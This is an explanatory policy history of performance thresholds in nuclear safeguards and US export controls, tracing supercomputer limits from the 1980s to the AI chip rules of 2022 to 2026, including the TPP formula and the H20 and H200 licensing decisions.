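The agency judges whether such a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figures, which allow for some loss in manufacture, are 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some critics consider them too high for a country with experienced weapon designers. The agency also aims to detect a diversion within a set time, ranging from about a month for material that is nearly ready for a bomb to about a year for natural uranium or reactor fuel that would need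 further enrichment. These quantities and detection times correspond closely to the "sufficient quantity" and "reasonable period" in the American Act of 1946, except that the agency applies them to material rather than to machines.

Under the standard agreement, a reactor or an isotope separation plant always counts as a facility. Most other places count only if they customarily use more than about a kilogram of nuclear material, measured on a scale that gives more weight to highly enriched uranium. A cyclotron laboratory with a few grams of uranium would fall well below this threshold, however powerful its beam. A country can also ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material from safeguards.

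Counting becomes less reliable as plants grow. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent. The error could be up to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so enough material for several bombs could be missing without anyone detecting the loss from the accounts. The agency therefore adds cameras, seals and frequent visits at large plants. A university laboratory is much easier to check because its stock fits in a cupboard.

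Comprehensive safeguards also depend on the user, regardless of quantity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them only of countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five that had, including the United States and the Soviet Union, voluntarily accept inspection of some civil plants but exclude their weapons plants. Japan must let inspectors into an enrichment plant, while the United States need not let them into an identical one. This difference has lasted for more than half a century, unlike the temporary one between Germany and Japan in 1947.

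The agency can count only the material it knows about, so it missed Iraq's calutrons. In 1997 it introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Those countries must also declare some machinery and research even if no nuclear material is involved, including development work on enrichment and the manufacture of electromagnetic isotope separators. The protocol exempts basic scientific research and work on medical or agricultural uses of radioisotopes, so a government would not have to declare experiments like Nishina's with geraniums and radioactive sodium.

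## Supercomputers in export law and in weapons laboratories

Governments that wanted to keep fast computers from weapons designers had to classify the machines themselves, because a computer that helps to design a bomb contains no uranium for nuclear inspectors to count. Supercomputers were arguably the first general-purpose machines that governments controlled mainly by a single performance number, which American officials have been revising since the early 1990s.

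### From a list of names to a number

Until the mid-1980s an American company needed the Commerce Department's approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, describes how personal computers made this requirement unworkable. Manufacturers around the world were selling millions of small machines through many dealers, so in January 1985 the department stopped controlling models such as the IBM PC-XT.

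In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate exports of supercomputers. For seven years the two governments worked from a list of the ten or so fastest models. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to suspect that the licensing decisions were arbitrary. A published speed threshold would at least let companies check whether their own products were covered. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 160 million arithmetic operations per second, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s.

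The next limit used a different measure, composite theoretical performance, which is expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. CoCom, the committee through which Western allies controlled exports to the communist bloc, adopted it in 1990. An official calculates the score from how fast each part of the processor works, how long the numbers it handles are and, to a lesser extent, how quickly data moves inside the machine. Nobody has to run a program, so the score doesn't depend on the software or the buyer's plans. It can also be far above the speed a user gets. In tests on radar images, the Intel Paragon, a parallel computer, sustained only 40 to 50 per cent of its peak rate.

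*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the later limits. In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Allies such as Japan could buy any computer without a licence, and countries such as Iran could buy almost none. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, an American company needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian customer or above 2,000 MTOPS to a military one. The third-tier rule therefore combined a test of the user with a test of capability. In August 2000 the administration replaced the two limits with a single limit for civilian and military customers.

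| Year | Limit in MTOPS | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer, agreed with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition, revised |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in third-tier countries |
| 1999 (announced July) | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in third-tier countries |
| 2000 (announced February) | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in third-tier countries |
| 2000 (August) | 28,000 | All buyers in third-tier countries |
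| 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in third-tier countries |
| 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in third-tier countries |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer.

### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining over these numbers with a method that anyone could repeat. They argued that a limit on computers makes sense only if some problem of great military importance requires a fast computer, some country of concern has the scientists and armed forces to use the answer, and the computers have features that let governments control them. A state that can calculate the shape of an advanced fighter but can't manufacture one gains little from the calculation, and a limit on machines that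 anyone can buy from a dealer achieves nothing.

From these premises they derived a range for the threshold. The floor is the performance of the fastest computer that a determined buyer could get despite export controls. To estimate it, they looked at how many machines of each model the makers sold and through how many channels, how small the machines were, and how easily an owner could add processors. They assumed that a new model would take up to two years to spread beyond control. They also took into account computers that countries of concern built themselves.

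To set the ceiling, they asked people who ran military programmes what the smallest computer was that could still do their work. It is often much smaller than the one they use. The F-22 fighter's designers, for example, had moved to faster machines over time but could have done the job on a computer less powerful than a supercomputer.

Let $U$ be the performance of the fastest uncontrollable computer, $F$ that of the fastest computer available in the countries of concern from other sources, and $a_i$ the minimum that application $i$ needs. A threshold $T$ that gives up nothing still worth protecting satisfies

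$$\max(U,F) \le T < \min\{a_i : a_i > \max(U,F)\}.$$

In mid-1995 the lower bound for the limit was about 4,200 MTOPS. The nearest important group of applications above it, which included sonar development and the processing of radar images, began at about 7,000. Another group began at about 10,000 and included military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear explosions by a country that already had test data. The government could therefore choose a limit anywhere from 4,200 to just under 7,000. *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995, which set the new civilian limit for the third tier at 7,000, the top of this range.

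The floor was projected to reach about 7,600 in 1997. The sonar and radar work would then drop out of the calculation, and the range would jump to between 7,600 and 10,000. The work would drop out because the government could no longer keep the necessary computers from anyone, not because anyone had decided that sonar for hunting submarines was harmless.

This makes the limit unlike the production-rate clause in the American atomic energy law of 1946, which depended on how much material a bomb needs, an amount that hardly changes. The computing power that a given weapons problem needs falls because programmers find better methods. Each time the government raised the limit, it therefore released machines that were at least as useful for weapons as when it had controlled them.

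Officials had originally justified export controls on supercomputers mainly by nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Goodman and colleagues concluded that by 1995 neither was still a good reason for control. The computing power needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode could no longer be controlled, and networks of ordinary workstations could break codes. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that American designers had used slide rules to design the first atomic bombs. More advanced weapons still needed more computing power, but few countries could build them.

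The most demanding remaining work was on board aircraft, ships and vehicles. A radar plane needs a powerful computer that is also small and light, uses little electricity and survives vibration. MTOPS measures none of these other requirements. For this purpose the government was measuring the wrong capability, because a room full of linked workstations could match the score of an airborne computer and still be useless on an aircraft.

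### The auditors' objections

Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise, with Patrick Homer in place of Burkhart, for *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which the Department of Commerce released in May 1998. The three found that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". They easily found military uses for fast computers, but struggled to find any that were extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that a lack of controllable computers would severely delay.

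*Export Controls* (1998), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reported that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not worked out how particular countries might use high-performance computers or at what level of performance. Officials could estimate the lowest practical export limit from sales brochures and trade magazines, which showed what computers were already widely available. To set the highest safe limit, they needed knowledge of foreign weapons programmes. Without it, they were liable to raise the limit whenever more powerful computers became widely available.

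Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) made the more basic objection that the system was ineffective because it covered individual machines, while buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Laboratories had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of 28,000 that the president had just set. One of the clusters that GAO pictured was at a research centre in India, a third-tier country. Raising the limit to 70,000 would not have solved the problem, because buyers could then have clustered the newly released machines. Commerce's technical advisers had examined three other ways to score a computer, but none dealt with clusters.

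A limit on each machine could also have missed the calutrons at Oak Ridge, but nuclear officials can instead set a limit for the whole plant, because it has to be built in one place. An export official who sees a shipment of workstations cannot tell how many others the buyer already owns or plans to connect.

Even if the controls could not stop a weapons programme, they could still delay it and raise its costs. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that a cluster is harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff have to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some programs also ran badly on clusters because the processors spent too much time waiting for data from one another. Goodman and colleagues had counted such delay and expense as a benefit of controls in 1995, but warned that the extra cost of evading a limit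 shrinks quickly once the limit falls below the floor.

GAO also disputed the 2002 increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The government had justified it partly by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be widely available. GAO surveyed ten companies and found only one that had such a system, according to IT World Canada, and called the decision "analytically weak". After years of raising limits too late, officials seem to have raised this one too early. The 1995 study had recommended a review at least once a year, based on what companies were already selling, which would have reduced both kinds of error.

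### The desktop that crossed the limit

In the autumn of 1999 the limit applied to a computer made for home and office use. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that Apple could not ship its new Power Mac G4 to China, Vietnam, Pakistan, much of the Middle East or the former Soviet Union, because American export rules classed it as a supercomputer. Apple's product marketing director was not optimistic about a quick solution.

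Apple used the export restriction to market the machine. Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, boasted at the launch that the government prohibited its export to more than 50 countries, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*. A television advertisement showed the computer surrounded by tanks and described PCs with Intel's Pentium chips as "harmless".

The boast was probably exaggerated. The G4 became freely exportable in January 2000, when one of the limits rose to 6,500 MTOPS, so it must have scored less than that. Even before the rise, the licensing limit for civilian buyers in China was 7,000. The G4 had evidently crossed the limit of 2,000, which applied to military buyers. Above the same limit, a law that Congress had passed in 1997 required companies to notify the Commerce Department before any sale to the third tier. They then needed a licence only if a government department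 objected within ten days. A graphic designer in Beijing could probably have bought a G4 after the seller gave this notice. The computer was also on the list of dual-use goods, so it was not classified as a munition.

President Clinton had announced the rise to 6,500 in July, before the G4 went on sale, but the same law made him wait six months before the new notification level took effect. The G4 exceeded the old limit for about four months, as TechJunkie recounts, even though the government had already decided that computers of its speed did not need the extra scrutiny.

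In 1995, Goodman and colleagues had put the lowest enforceable limit at more than 4,000 MTOPS, over twice the actual limit of 2,000. By 1999, a limit that low was bound to cover some consumer product eventually. The mistake did little damage because its consequences were delay and paperwork, and because Apple could lobby against it.

### A new formula

By 2006 the government had abandoned MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old score failed to separate cheap clusters from specially ordered supercomputers, which mattered more for national security. The score also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which ordinary PC chips had become very good at to play video and sound. This could inflate their apparent scientific performance by up to a factor of two.

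The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, the precise arithmetic that scientific simulations use. It then multiplies the speed by a weight:

$$\text{APP} = W \times R,$$

where $R$ is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second. $W$ is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. (If a computer has both kinds, the official adds up their scores.) The new limit was 0.75. A vector supercomputer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a machine with ordinary processors could run at 2.5 trillion, three times as fast.

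The weights came from comparing how the two kinds of machine performed on real applications, so the score better reflected what a user could do with the computer. They also made the capability test partly a test of design, because of two computers with the same peak speed, one could now exceed the limit while the other did not, depending on how they were built. The limit still reflected what buyers could get elsewhere, since the bureau set it partly in view of the clusters that China already had among the world's 500 fastest computers.

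A few parts of the rules were far out of date. One anti-terrorism control still started at 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386, a PC chip from the 1980s. The bureau calculated the chip's score under the new formula, rounded it up and set the control at 0.00001, rather than raising the threshold to reflect newer computers.

Adjusted peak performance leaves out arithmetic on short numbers. That made sense in 2006, when such arithmetic was used mostly for multimedia, but AI developers later came to train their models largely with it. A chip can therefore be excellent for AI and have an unremarkable adjusted peak performance. The newer score for AI chips, total processing performance, counts this arithmetic again.

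### What remains in 2026

The controls on supercomputers remain in force alongside the newer rules for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the limit from 29 to 70, effective 14 March 2023. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 42 member countries by then, is the group of exporters that replaced CoCom after the Cold War. Its members had noticed that large database servers for banks, hospitals and fraud detection were approaching the old limit, and they chose 70 to leave room for a few years' growth. The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the increase only kept pace with the industry.

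The bureau's reasoning did not concern weapons. It raised the limit to avoid controlling bank servers, which is a sensible reason but does not explain what the limit still protects. The bureau did not identify a military task that needs a score of 70 and could not be done with 29.

As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required exporters to state a computer's adjusted peak performance when they applied for a licence. For a high-performance computer going to a third-tier country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, they also had to submit a security plan, signed by the end user and meant to ensure peaceful use. Officials use the performance figure to decide which sales to review, but then have to rely on the end user's promise about how the computer will be used.

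### One design, two kinds of work

The American weapons laboratories show why a score cannot replace that promise. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which grew out of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons on the supercomputer El Capitan. The United States relies on such simulations to maintain its weapons without test explosions. The laboratory also has Tuolumne, a smaller computer with the same design and kind of processor, which scientists use for unclassified research.

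El Capitan's peak speed is about 2.8 million trillion 64-bit operations per second, and Tuolumne's is about a tenth of that. Even with the lower weight of 0.3, El Capitan scores about twelve thousand times the export limit of 70, and Tuolumne more than a thousand times. A capability test with a threshold anywhere near the present limit would put both in the same class.

An official could classify both machines correctly by setting a threshold between them, but only because the laboratory happened to buy a bigger machine for weapons than for open science. If it had divided El Capitan into ten parts, each would have been about the size of Tuolumne and could still have run smaller or slower weapons simulations. Tuolumne itself could run them if the laboratory gave it the programs and the necessary security.

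Los Alamos brought the Venado supercomputer into service in 2024, and scientists first used it for open research. In January 2025, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced an agreement to run OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado for national security research, as a shared resource for the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. According to later reports, Los Alamos has moved the computer to a classified network for this purpose. The public record of the move consists mostly of statements by the laboratory and the company, and outsiders cannot see which problems the staff now work on. A design test or a capability test would classify Venado the same way before and after the move, but a use test would classify it differently.

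### What an inspector could learn from the hardware

An inspector who could walk around Tuolumne or Venado but not log in could work out the machine's peak speed from the number and specifications of its processors, and therefore the largest calculation it could finish in a month. The memory would limit the size of the problem, and the inspector could tell from the network whether the processors could work together on one problem or only on many separate ones. A small computer built to survive vibration would suggest use in an aircraft or a vehicle.

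All of this would help rule out some kinds of work, but very little of it would show what the owner was doing, because a weapons simulation and a climate model both need fast processors, a lot of memory and a good network. Guards, locked doors and a cable to a classified network would be better clues, but they are evidence about the user, and an owner can change them without altering the processors.

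To find out more, the inspector would need to watch the computer being used. American export licences in the early 1990s could require round-the-clock surveillance, restricted access, or software that recorded the computer's activity. Such records could reveal an unauthorised program if the owner had not falsified them and the inspector could recognise what the program did. The owner also has to let the inspector in. China allowed no American checks on exported computers until 1998, and by January 2002 the United States had a backlog of about 700 inspections there, some of them for computers that were no longer fast enough to need control.

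Without such checks, officials have tended to rely on a computer's location. In the 1990s Russia obtained 16 IBM computers by evading American licence rules and installed them at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov. The United States first demanded them back, but after two years of negotiation it accepted their transfer to a new commercial computing centre in the same town, which opened in October 1999. The move did not change what the computers could do, so the agreement depended on Russia controlling who used them.

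Hardware alone is not enough to simulate a nuclear weapon. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that a reliable simulation of a nuclear explosion also requires programs and data that come partly from real tests, which few countries have conducted and whose results those countries guard closely. An inspector would learn far more from finding these programs on a civilian computer than from examining its processors. But programs and data are much harder to track than uranium, because an owner can copy them without depleting the original, run them overnight and erase them before the inspector arrives, with no visible change to the processors.

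## Export thresholds for AI chips, 2022 to 2026

For decades, American officials had used performance thresholds to control exports of whole computers. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a threshold for individual AI chips going to China. By the end of 2026, it had changed how it measured performance, extended the threshold to other countries, and licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers, including a model that scores more than three times the threshold.

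### The military reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives mostly military reasons for the controls. It says China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It says China was also using them in calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also gives a human rights reason, the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

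Goodman and colleagues concluded in 1995 that nuclear weapons no longer justified limits on computers, because designing a basic weapon takes so little computation. The bureau had a stronger case for limits in 2022, because its argument concerned a country that already had nuclear weapons and wanted better ones.

The bureau had first tried to control exports according to who the user was. Between 2015 and 2021 it put 28 of the Chinese organisations affected by the 2022 rule on its Entity List, which requires a licence to export many American goods to them. It believed that four of them were involved with supercomputers used for nuclear explosive work. But exporters can obey a rule about users only if they know who the user is. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation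 of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the 2022 rule, describes how this policy made it much harder to identify sales that would be "only for civil end uses".

Officials turned to a capability test partly because they no longer trusted what buyers told them about how AI chips would be used. They acknowledged that systems built from the chips had "multiple uses", and did not claim that the chips were military in themselves.

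### The first test

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The bureau calculated the score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scored 4,800, as did one that performed 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Many AI chips work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so their scores are roughly the same at either length.

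The first condition was about training, because chips that train a model together sit idle much of the time if the links between them are slow.

Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip from 2020, barely met both conditions. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and its score was 4,992, so officials had probably drawn the limits around it. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either figure. Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second without reducing its processing speed, and sold the chip in China as the A800. It later did much the same with the faster H100, and called the Chinese version the H800.

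In 2023 the bureau acknowledged that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It dropped the condition on links between chips and changed how it calculated the performance score.

### Total processing performance

The new score is total processing performance, or TPP. It is based on how fast a chip can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. If $M$ is the number of these combined steps that a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies, then

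$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b.$$

The formula for a chip's total processing performance includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each combined multiply-and-add step as two operations. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If it can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest score.

Companies had complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation". The rule also took the bit length from the longest input or output. The A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but can keep the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reading might have doubled its score. The Bureau of Industry and Security settled this by taking the bit length only from the inputs to the multiplication.

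An exporter can calculate the score from a data sheet, but has to choose the right figure. Nvidia advertises the H100, in its fastest server version, at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. This assumes that the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. The rule counts the speed without skipping, which is about 989 trillion. For the A100 the corresponding figure is 312 trillion, and for the H20, a later chip that Nvidia made for China, it is 148 trillion. Halving each figure gives $M$:

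$$\text{A100: } 2 \times 156 \times 16 = 4{,}992$$

$$\text{H100: } 2 \times 494.5 \times 16 = 15{,}824$$

$$\text{H20: } 2 \times 74 \times 16 = 2{,}368$$

The A100 is 4 per cent above the threshold of 4,800, the H100 scores more than three times the threshold, and the H20 scores about half of it.

A company could have avoided a limit on TPP alone by selling two small chips in place of one large one. The bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern transistor designs counts, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap circuits of an older design.

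The strictest controls apply to a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If Nvidia cut the A100's design in half, each half would have a TPP of only 2,496, but its density would still be about 6.0, so the rule would still cover it. A quarter of an A100 would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall below the thresholds. A buyer could link many such quarters, but would need four times as many chips and far more wiring.

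A second tier covers somewhat weaker chips, those with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

| Chip | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
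| H100 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H20 falls outside the second tier because its TPP is 32 points too low for one condition and its performance density is 0.3 too low for the other. Nvidia built it on the same large die as the H100 and disabled most of its arithmetic capacity. The density limit encouraged this wasteful design, because a small chip with the same TPP would have been too dense.

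TPP is calculated for a single chip, so ten H100s have the same classification as ten thousand. Adjusted peak performance, the older score for supercomputers, adds up all the processors in a machine. When a company complained that the two limits were inconsistent, the bureau replied that they measured different things.

### What TPP leaves out

Exporters calculate a chip's TPP from the manufacturer's claimed maximum performance, so the figure is the same whether the chip runs a weather model, runs a weapons model or is never used.

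The score also depends mainly on a chip's speed at the kind of arithmetic that AI uses. A traditional simulation of a nuclear explosion needs precise 64-bit numbers, and the H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second on them. If only 64-bit operations counted, its score would be $67 \times 64 = 4{,}288$, below the threshold. The H100 is controlled because of its speed on shorter numbers. The bureau's reasons in 2022 included the simulation of nuclear weapons, but the limit fits its concerns about autonomous systems and military planning much better.

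TPP also leaves out how fast a chip can read from memory. A chip running a language model has to read the model's stored numbers from memory to produce each new word, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 about 3,350. With a 70-gigabyte model serving one user at a time, the H20 could produce at most about 57 words a second and the H100 about 48, although the H20's TPP is only 15 per cent of the H100's. The H20 is a poor chip for training but a good one for running a finished model, which a military planning system would presumably do every day.

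### Data centres, destinations and owners

The 2023 rule also contains a design test. It exempts a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if it was not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip, has a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of about 6.6, so it needs a licence for China. Nvidia's RTX 4080, a gaming chip, is exempt even though its TPP and density are higher, at about 3,100 and 8.2.

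Above a TPP of 4,800, the difference in treatment is smaller but remains. The RTX 4090, another gaming chip, has a TPP of nearly 5,300, higher than the A100's. Under the 2023 rule, the seller could send it to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for any objection, as long as the buyer and use were not military. The A100 needed a full licence, which officials would normally refuse.

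The bureau wanted to keep the limits from gradually covering more consumer chips as they became faster, which had happened with Apple's desktop under the 1999 limits. The exemption probably spares many harmless sales. But it depends on how a manufacturer markets its chips, and a developer with enough gaming chips and time can train a model on them.

The bureau applied another design test to finished machines. A general-purpose computer is covered if it contains even one controlled chip. Companies asked the bureau to exempt civilian products with a single such chip, and it refused. But it told them to classify specialised equipment, such as a DNA sequencer, without regard to the chip inside. The chip can do the same arithmetic in either machine, though it is harder to use for other purposes in a sequencer.

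Officials used the capability test to identify which chips to review, but their decisions depended largely on the destination and the buyer's ownership. In 2022 the licence requirement for these chips covered only China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to other countries under American arms embargoes and to many more that it listed for security or missile concerns, except for close partners. Under the 2023 rule a Chinese company that wanted an H100 could expect a refusal, and a Saudi company could expect a licence. A French company needed no licence unless its ultimate parent was in China or another embargoed country.

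### The diffusion rule and the H20

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the diffusion rule. It extended licensing of the most powerful chips to most of the world and added controls on the unpublished weights (the internal numbers) of some advanced models. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely. Most other countries could each import up to 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, not counting some exempt sales. This was enough for about 50,000 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each.

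Here the bureau used TPP to measure quantity. It could add up the scores of all the chips going to a country and cap the total, which partly answered the objection that buyers can link many small machines together. The cap applied regardless of what the chips were for, so it could have blocked purchases by a hospital as well as by an army.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. According to CustomsMobile, the rule's text was still in the regulations in late August 2026, and included an instruction to make separate applications for countries with a TPP allocation.

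In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or link speeds. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 complied with the published limits, as Nvidia had designed it to. Officials had found that the limits measured the wrong thing for this chip, and they corrected the mistake in a private letter to Nvidia before they changed the published test.

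Three months later they reversed the decision, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August President Trump said that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Neither the reversal nor the payment changed what the H20 could do, so any danger its memory posed in April remained.

China then imposed restrictions of its own. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

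### The terms for the H200

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but more and faster memory. According to JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, for a 25 per cent fee. On the same day the Justice Department announced a case against a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China. It valued the exports and attempted exports at $160 million or more.

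The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Officials had normally refused licences to export advanced chips to China. They would now consider each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The published test had not previously included memory bandwidth.

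These thresholds seem to have been based on existing products, since the MI325X has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900, just under 21,000. The bureau did not identify a military task that becomes possible at 21,000. The 1995 method of Goodman and colleagues would have required officials to find such a task, or to show that China could already get equally fast chips elsewhere.

Most of the new conditions protected American customers. An exporter had to show that the sale would not delay any order in the United States or take up factory capacity needed for American buyers. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Senate had voted in October 2025 to give American buyers priority, but Congress left the provision out of the final defence bill.

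The sale also had to be for a non-military use and user, and the Chinese buyer had to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment in the United States to confirm the chips' performance. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so they would have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The government raised tariffs on advanced chips at the same time, presumably to collect its fee. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the tariffs used the same performance thresholds as the export policy.

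A laboratory can measure a chip's total processing performance (TPP) quite reliably, but officials still had to depend on the buyer's paperwork to keep the chip from the army, as they had with supercomputers.

The bureau kept its policy of refusing licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its data centre in Malaysia.

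Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That competitive benefit may justify the sales, but it would not show whether the chips are as useful to China's armed forces as the bureau claimed in 2022.

### Licences, deliveries and Congress

China was slow to accept the offer. When the rule came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already describing China as "rejecting" the H200, as Roy noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). American officials kept approving licences. Kessler pressed his staff to go faster, according to three people quoted anonymously in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

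On 14 July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, Chinese authorities began admitting some H200s under their own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. By then, Chinese chips had taken much of the market.

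In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let lawmakers block sales of advanced chips to China, much as they can block arms sales. On 19 November its chairman, Brian Mast, used a power in the export control law to publish the licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter.

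The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some buyers were added only after the bureau had approved their licences. Being on the list does not in itself prevent a company from buying American chips, but the bureau approved these sales on condition that the user was not military.

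The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to sell through firms that might be fronts for smuggling. The records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, do not show that large numbers of chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

That same day a new rule took effect for chips that never enter China. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, a practice the bureau had noted in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The bureau also required licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia,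 Singapore and Thailand, because it feared sellers there would divert them. It exempted qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries from this requirement, subject to reporting.

The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. Those limits had just become much looser for China itself. By December 2026 a Chinese company could apply to buy H200s for use in China under the January terms, while a foreign data centre might also need a licence to rent the same chips to that company.

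### Have the limits worked?

The 2022 limit did not stop Chinese developers from training strong models. DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or some 57 days on the whole cluster. Nvidia had made the H800 to get round the 2022 limit and could sell it legally until the bureau changed the rule. V3 is therefore better evidence that the limit was badly drawn than that the controls had failed, as critics claimed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said a few months before V3's release that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

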